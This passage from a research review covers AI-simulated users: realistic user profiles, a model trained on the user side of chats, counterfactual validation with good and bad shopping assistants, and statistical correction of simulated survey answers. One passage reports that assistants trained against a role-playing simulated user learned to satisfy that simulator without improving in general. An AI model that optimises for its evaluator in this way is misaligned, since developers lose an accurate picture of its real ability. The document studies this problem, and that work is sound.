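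Another drawback of instructions about mood is that models exaggerate them to different degrees. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) examined the instructions that τ-bench already contains, such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o simply wrote that it was upset. Such instructions raised the average length of GPT-5 mini's messages from 514 to 1,218 characters and its use of frustrated words from 2.1 to 16.7 percent, while GPT-4o's messages barely changed.

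When Zhu and colleagues removed the instructions, the agent's average success across six simulators rose from 61.4 to 68.4 percent on retail tasks but barely changed on airline tasks. Two companies that simulate the same difficult customers with different models are therefore running different tests.

### Copying the habits of real users

*Real or Robotic?* (2026) compared 100,000 real WildChat dialogues with simulated versions and found that models did better at simulating people who already wrote like them. It also found low overall agreement between the two sets in style and in how the conversations developed.

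Zhu and colleagues tried to make simulated users more varied by giving them the habits of real ones. GPT-4o read each WildChat user's messages and wrote up to 15 commands for the simulator, usually with quoted examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, followed by a quote of the user doing so. Without an example, a command can produce a caricature. The resulting library has 7,275 profiles.

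In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o played the user in reruns of 600 real conversations, with and without a profile. A GPT-4o judge then compared each simulated conversation with the real one to assess whether the two users matched.

| | Match without profile (%) | Match with profile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Writing style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Sharing of information | 7.7 | 36.0 |
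| Pace and order | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

Knowledge, which matched nearly every time anyway, inflates the averages. For the other four rows, the average rose from 7 to 33 percent, so the simulated user still failed to match two thirds of the time.

The test was also easier than predicting how someone will behave in a new conversation. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from the conversation under test but kept commands that GPT-4o had derived from it. Of the 600 cases, 530 needed this cleaning. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results. Nobody measured how often two conversations by the same real person would match.

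The profiles had a smaller and less certain effect on agents. With profiled customers, the average success rate of a GPT-4.1 agent on τ-bench fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail. The changes for individual simulators ranged from a drop of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, so with only six simulators either average could easily be due to chance. The 15.5-point drop came from gpt-oss-20b, which according to Zhu and colleagues ignores the message containing the profile. If so, realistic habits cannot explain that drop. Without that model, the average drop is 5.3 points on airline tasks and 1.1 on retail.

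Some of the failures are realistic. One terse customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. In other failures, the simulated customer followed its profile instead of its task. One was supposed to insist on a refund five times, but it had a hesitant profile and accepted a cancellation at the first offer. The experiment had no human customers, so it can't show whether the profiles made the test more accurate.

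RealUserSim can only reuse the habits of users in its library. Kantharuban and Mueller's CUE method instead converts each conversation into a set of numbers, models how these numbers vary among users, and turns new combinations into instructions. It can therefore create simulated users who resemble the population without copying any one person.

### Training on the user's side of the conversation

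A developer can also train a model to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train such a model, UserLM. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to predict the user's first message from this summary, and each later user message from the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

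On conversations from a different collection, the 8-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the ordinary assistant version of Llama 3 8B. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A value of 7.4 is equivalent to picking each next token from 7.4 equally likely options. Training worked better starting from a base model than from an assistant, which supports the view that assistant training is one cause of unrealistic simulated users.

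| | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises when the user ended the conversation (F1 score, out of 100) | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else (%) | 94.7 | 71.0 |
| Chance that the text is human, according to an AI detector (%) | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Score of a GPT-4o assistant on maths and coding tasks | 57.4 | 74.6 |

The F1 score combines the share of real endings the model caught with the share of its predicted endings that were right. GPT-4o's low score means it almost never stopped. This fault also matters for simulating customers who walk away.

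Naous and colleagues consider the assistant's lower score with UserLM a more realistic estimate, but they did not have people attempt the same maths and coding tasks. UserLM conveyed 77 percent of the necessary information, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o. It also added its own requirements, such as banning certain built-in functions, far more often (43.8 versus 1.1 percent). Real users also leave out information and add requirements, but nobody knows whether they do so as often. In customer service, where the instructions are long and exact, agents did worse with UserLM than with people. UserLM is probably a better model of someone chatting casually than of a customer with a detailed task.

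#### Testing the trained assistant on people

The most useful evidence about trained simulators comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. In one comparison, 283 people worked on a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. In another, language models judged the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users.

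| Simulated user in training | Wins over the original assistant, judged by people (%) | Wins over the original assistant on WildBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| The same, starting from a real first message | not tested | 59.9 |
| Model with a persona | not tested | 61.3 |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 58.1 | 68.4 |

Training with the ordinary role-playing model made no detectable difference to people. Training with the model that learned from real users produced a modest but clear improvement (95 percent confidence interval: 54.3 to 61.8 percent). Personas helped on WildBench, but less than training on real messages did.

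With the role-playing user, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, at 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the simulator trained on real messages, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed this difference. Assistants can evidently learn to satisfy one kind of simulated user without getting better in general, so it is worth testing them with a simulator they did not train with.

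Larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants. But when the simulator was trained on real messages, increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's WildBench win rate from 67.9 to 75.0 percent.

WildBench somewhat favours this simulator, because the benchmark's requests come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The human comparison doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the simulator's advantage over role-playing was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding, where success depends less on responding to the user.

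### A good shop assistant and a bad one

A simulator trained on real conversations may only have memorised how people usually behave. If most of those conversations went well, its simulated users may stay calm when an assistant is useless. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe a test for this that they developed with colleagues at Google.

Researchers collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They randomly assigned each person either a good assistant or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and used a degraded search engine. Participants did not know there were two assistants. Afterwards, they reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn of the conversation.

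The researchers then trained a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant and had it talk to the bad one. This method, which they call counterfactual validation, directly tests the effect gap. Suppose the share of frustrated people rises from 10 percent with the good assistant to 60 percent with the bad one, while the simulator's share rises from 10 to 25 percent. The simulator matches real people exactly with the good assistant, but its effect gap is −35 points, so it would miss most of the harm caused by a bad update.

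The test compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models, each in 300 conversations with each assistant:

- One that relied on a prompt largely failed to adapt to the bad assistant and remained unnaturally polite and patient.
- One that saw similar real conversations before each message became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions.
- One that Google had trained on the real conversations reacted in the same way.

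The last two reacted in the same direction as people even though they had seen no conversations with the bad assistant, so they had either learned something about how people respond to poor service or kept that knowledge from earlier training. A separate program trained to tell real from simulated conversations still identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar.

The participants were paid, and the researchers had told them that the assistant was an experimental prototype, so ordinary shoppers might lose patience sooner. The study also included only one kind of bad assistant, and a simulator that reacts to irrelevant suggestions may not react to an assistant that is rude or pushes an expensive coat.

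### Limiting what the simulator knows

Meshi and Goldman list encyclopedic knowledge among the faults of simulated users, and giving those users realistic habits does not remove it. The profiles in RealUserSim did not change how closely simulated users matched real users' knowledge overall, and they lowered the match from 99 to 89 percent in conversations about technology. Instructions such as using technical terms accurately made some simulated users sound more expert than the real users had been.

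That measure compares the expertise users display, so it may miss a user who secretly knows the answer. Naous and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, named one or two of the options in 61 percent of cases, while UserLM-8B did so in 6 percent. Because wrong answers also count, the test is a better measure of whether a model slips back into the assistant's role than of how much it knows.

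In Huang's study of pushback, telling a model to use only what the user has shown they know was a partial remedy. Removing knowledge from a simulated person is harder than adding a habit, because the model must represent a mistaken belief well enough to express it without the correct information affecting what it writes.

### Choosing what goes into a profile

More detail does not always improve a simulation. Na and colleagues greatly improved their simulated players by adding information about how real players react to free-riding, which they chose by experiment. They took candidate traits from earlier research and had a language model score them from 0 to 10 in records of real games, only where the record gave direct evidence. They then tried the traits one at a time, kept the one that improved the simulation most, and tested it on new participants playing under new rules.

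They repeated this for two other games. In one, three people trade chips that are worth different amounts to different players. In the other, two players each request a sum of money and can earn a bonus that depends on the other's request. The scale is the same as before, where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is a match as close as another group of people would produce.

| | No profile | Best single trait | All traits | Best general-purpose persona |
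|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 18.6 |
| Trading chips | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| Requesting money | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

A single well-chosen trait did at least as well as the full list, and clearly better in the trading game. The general-purpose personas contained survey answers or demographic details that had little to do with the decision.

A profile that improves predictions in one game can worsen them in another. Profiles from the money-request game lowered the score in the public goods game to −68.0. Even within the money-request game, the best trait improved the predicted distribution of requests overall, but a stricter comparison for each set of payoffs showed better predictions with no profile. The profile therefore helped predict how often people would make each request, but not how a particular change in the rules would affect their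 requests, which is what a policymaker usually wants to know.

Profiles have also helped in conversations. According to Zhou and colleagues, *SimulatorArena*, a 2025 study led by Yao Dou, found that results from simulated users with profiles correlated better with human evaluations. But they also cite the study as evidence that adding a profile alone is not a reliable repair.

### From informal validation to statistical correction

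However realistic a simulator is, a researcher still has to decide whether to trust its answer to a new question. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to decide. In what they call heuristic validation, the researcher shows that simulated and real people agree in some cases, then uses only simulated people in similar cases. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects some answers to the new question from real people and uses them to measure and remove the simulation's error.

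Heuristic validation can fail even when the simulation is usually right. If a model slightly overestimates donations by one party's supporters and slightly underestimates donations by the other's, its average error may be zero while its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labels from a language model were 90 percent accurate, but a statistic calculated from them was off by about 30 percent. The statistic's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

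They also cite a large replication of psychology and management studies by Ziyan Cui and colleagues, in which simulated people showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where real people had shown none, depending on the model. Informal checks are still reasonable for exploratory work, such as choosing which of 20 questionnaires to try on people first, because the human study that follows can expose any errors.

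#### The corrected estimate

For an average, the simplest correction is

corrected estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the paired people

where the paired people are real respondents whom the model has also simulated individually.

Suppose a researcher simulates 50,000 adults, and 70 percent of them support a policy. The researcher also asks 500 real adults and simulates each of them. Support is 57 percent among the real adults and 69 percent among their simulated versions, so the simulation overstates their support by 12 points. The corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58 percent.

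The researcher could have ignored the simulation and reported 57 percent. The correction adds a point because the simulated versions of these 500 people were slightly less supportive than the simulated population, which suggests that the sample was, by chance, slightly less supportive than the real population.

How much weight this clue deserves depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore adds a weight λ:

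estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average among the paired people − simulated average among everyone)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, 57 − (69 − 70) = 58. Setting λ = 0 gives the human result alone, 57, and λ = 0.5 gives 57.5.

#### What the simulation adds

Let n be the number of paired people, σ_H and σ_S the standard deviations of real and simulated answers, and r the correlation between a person's real and simulated answers. With a very large number of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

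(σ_H² − 2λrσ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_H/σ_S, where it equals σ_H²(1 − r²)/n. The mean of the human answers alone has a variance of σ_H²/n, so the simulation makes the human sample as informative as one that is 1/(1 − r²) times as large.

| Correlation r | Gain | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 980 |
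| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,632 |

The weight matters most when the simulation is poor. If real and simulated answers vary equally and r is 0.2, the simple correction with λ = 1 gives an estimate with 1.6 times the variance of one based on the human answers alone. The 500 people would give only as precise an estimate as about 313 would without the simulation.

A simulator that is 12 points too favourable towards everything can still be valuable, because the correction removes a constant error completely. But it must be able to tell supporters from opponents, or it is no use here even if its average is exactly right. A low spread ratio can also be corrected, since a larger λ stretches the simulated answers back out. If all the simulated people give the same answer, though, as they did about benefit fraud in Singapore, no λ can spread the answers out and the estimate is just the human average.

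The same calculation could correct an AI system's success rate if real users repeat some of the simulated conversations. In the British medical trial, simulated patients' success in naming conditions across the ten scenarios was almost unrelated to real people's. A correction based on differences between those scenarios would have produced a valid average, but nearly all the information would have come from the real people.

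Gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of no more than 13 percent. If the formula for averages carries over, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Another team, which worked with 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14 percent, the equivalent of 14 extra interviews. That may not be worth the trouble for a survey, but the same percentage could save a lot of money in an expensive health trial.

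Better simulators could increase the gain, but not without limit, since people do not always repeat their own answers.

#### Assumptions and missing people

The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The paired people and the larger simulated sample represent the same population, or the researcher knows how to weight them so that they do.
- The model has not learned from the answers used to correct it.
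- The human sample is large enough for the estimated error to be stable.

The last condition is easy to underestimate. With 100 paired people and support near 58 percent, even a simulation with an r of 0.7 only reduces the margin of error from about 10 points to about 7. A million simulated answers would not reduce it further. The guarantee also applies across many samples, so any single corrected estimate can still be wrong.

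Correcting the overall average does not correct the average for each group. An average error of −12 points could come from an error of −24 points in one half of the population and none in the other. A researcher who wants separate figures needs enough people with both real and simulated answers in each half. The researcher could instead model how the error varies with age, education or other characteristics and subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer, but this also requires real people with those characteristics.

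The hardest problem arises when the human sample lacks some kinds of people. Suppose that 10 percent of the population never answers surveys, and that only 20 percent of this group supports the policy, compared with 58 percent of everyone else. True support is 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 20 = 54.2 percent. Suppose also that the model simulates 70 percent support in both groups. The paired sample contains only people who answer surveys, so it shows the model overestimating support by 12 points. Subtracting 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 58 percent, which is almost 4 points too high.

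The simulated population may well include people who refuse surveys, but the researcher has no real answers from them and so can't discover that the model's error for them is −50 points. Simulating more of them makes the wrong figure more precise, and weighting doesn't help because the human sample contains none of them. Luke Guerdan and colleagues have developed a version for human samples that differ from the target population, which remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right. When a group is missing entirely, researchers have to assume how its members resemble other people, and they can't test that assumption with the data.
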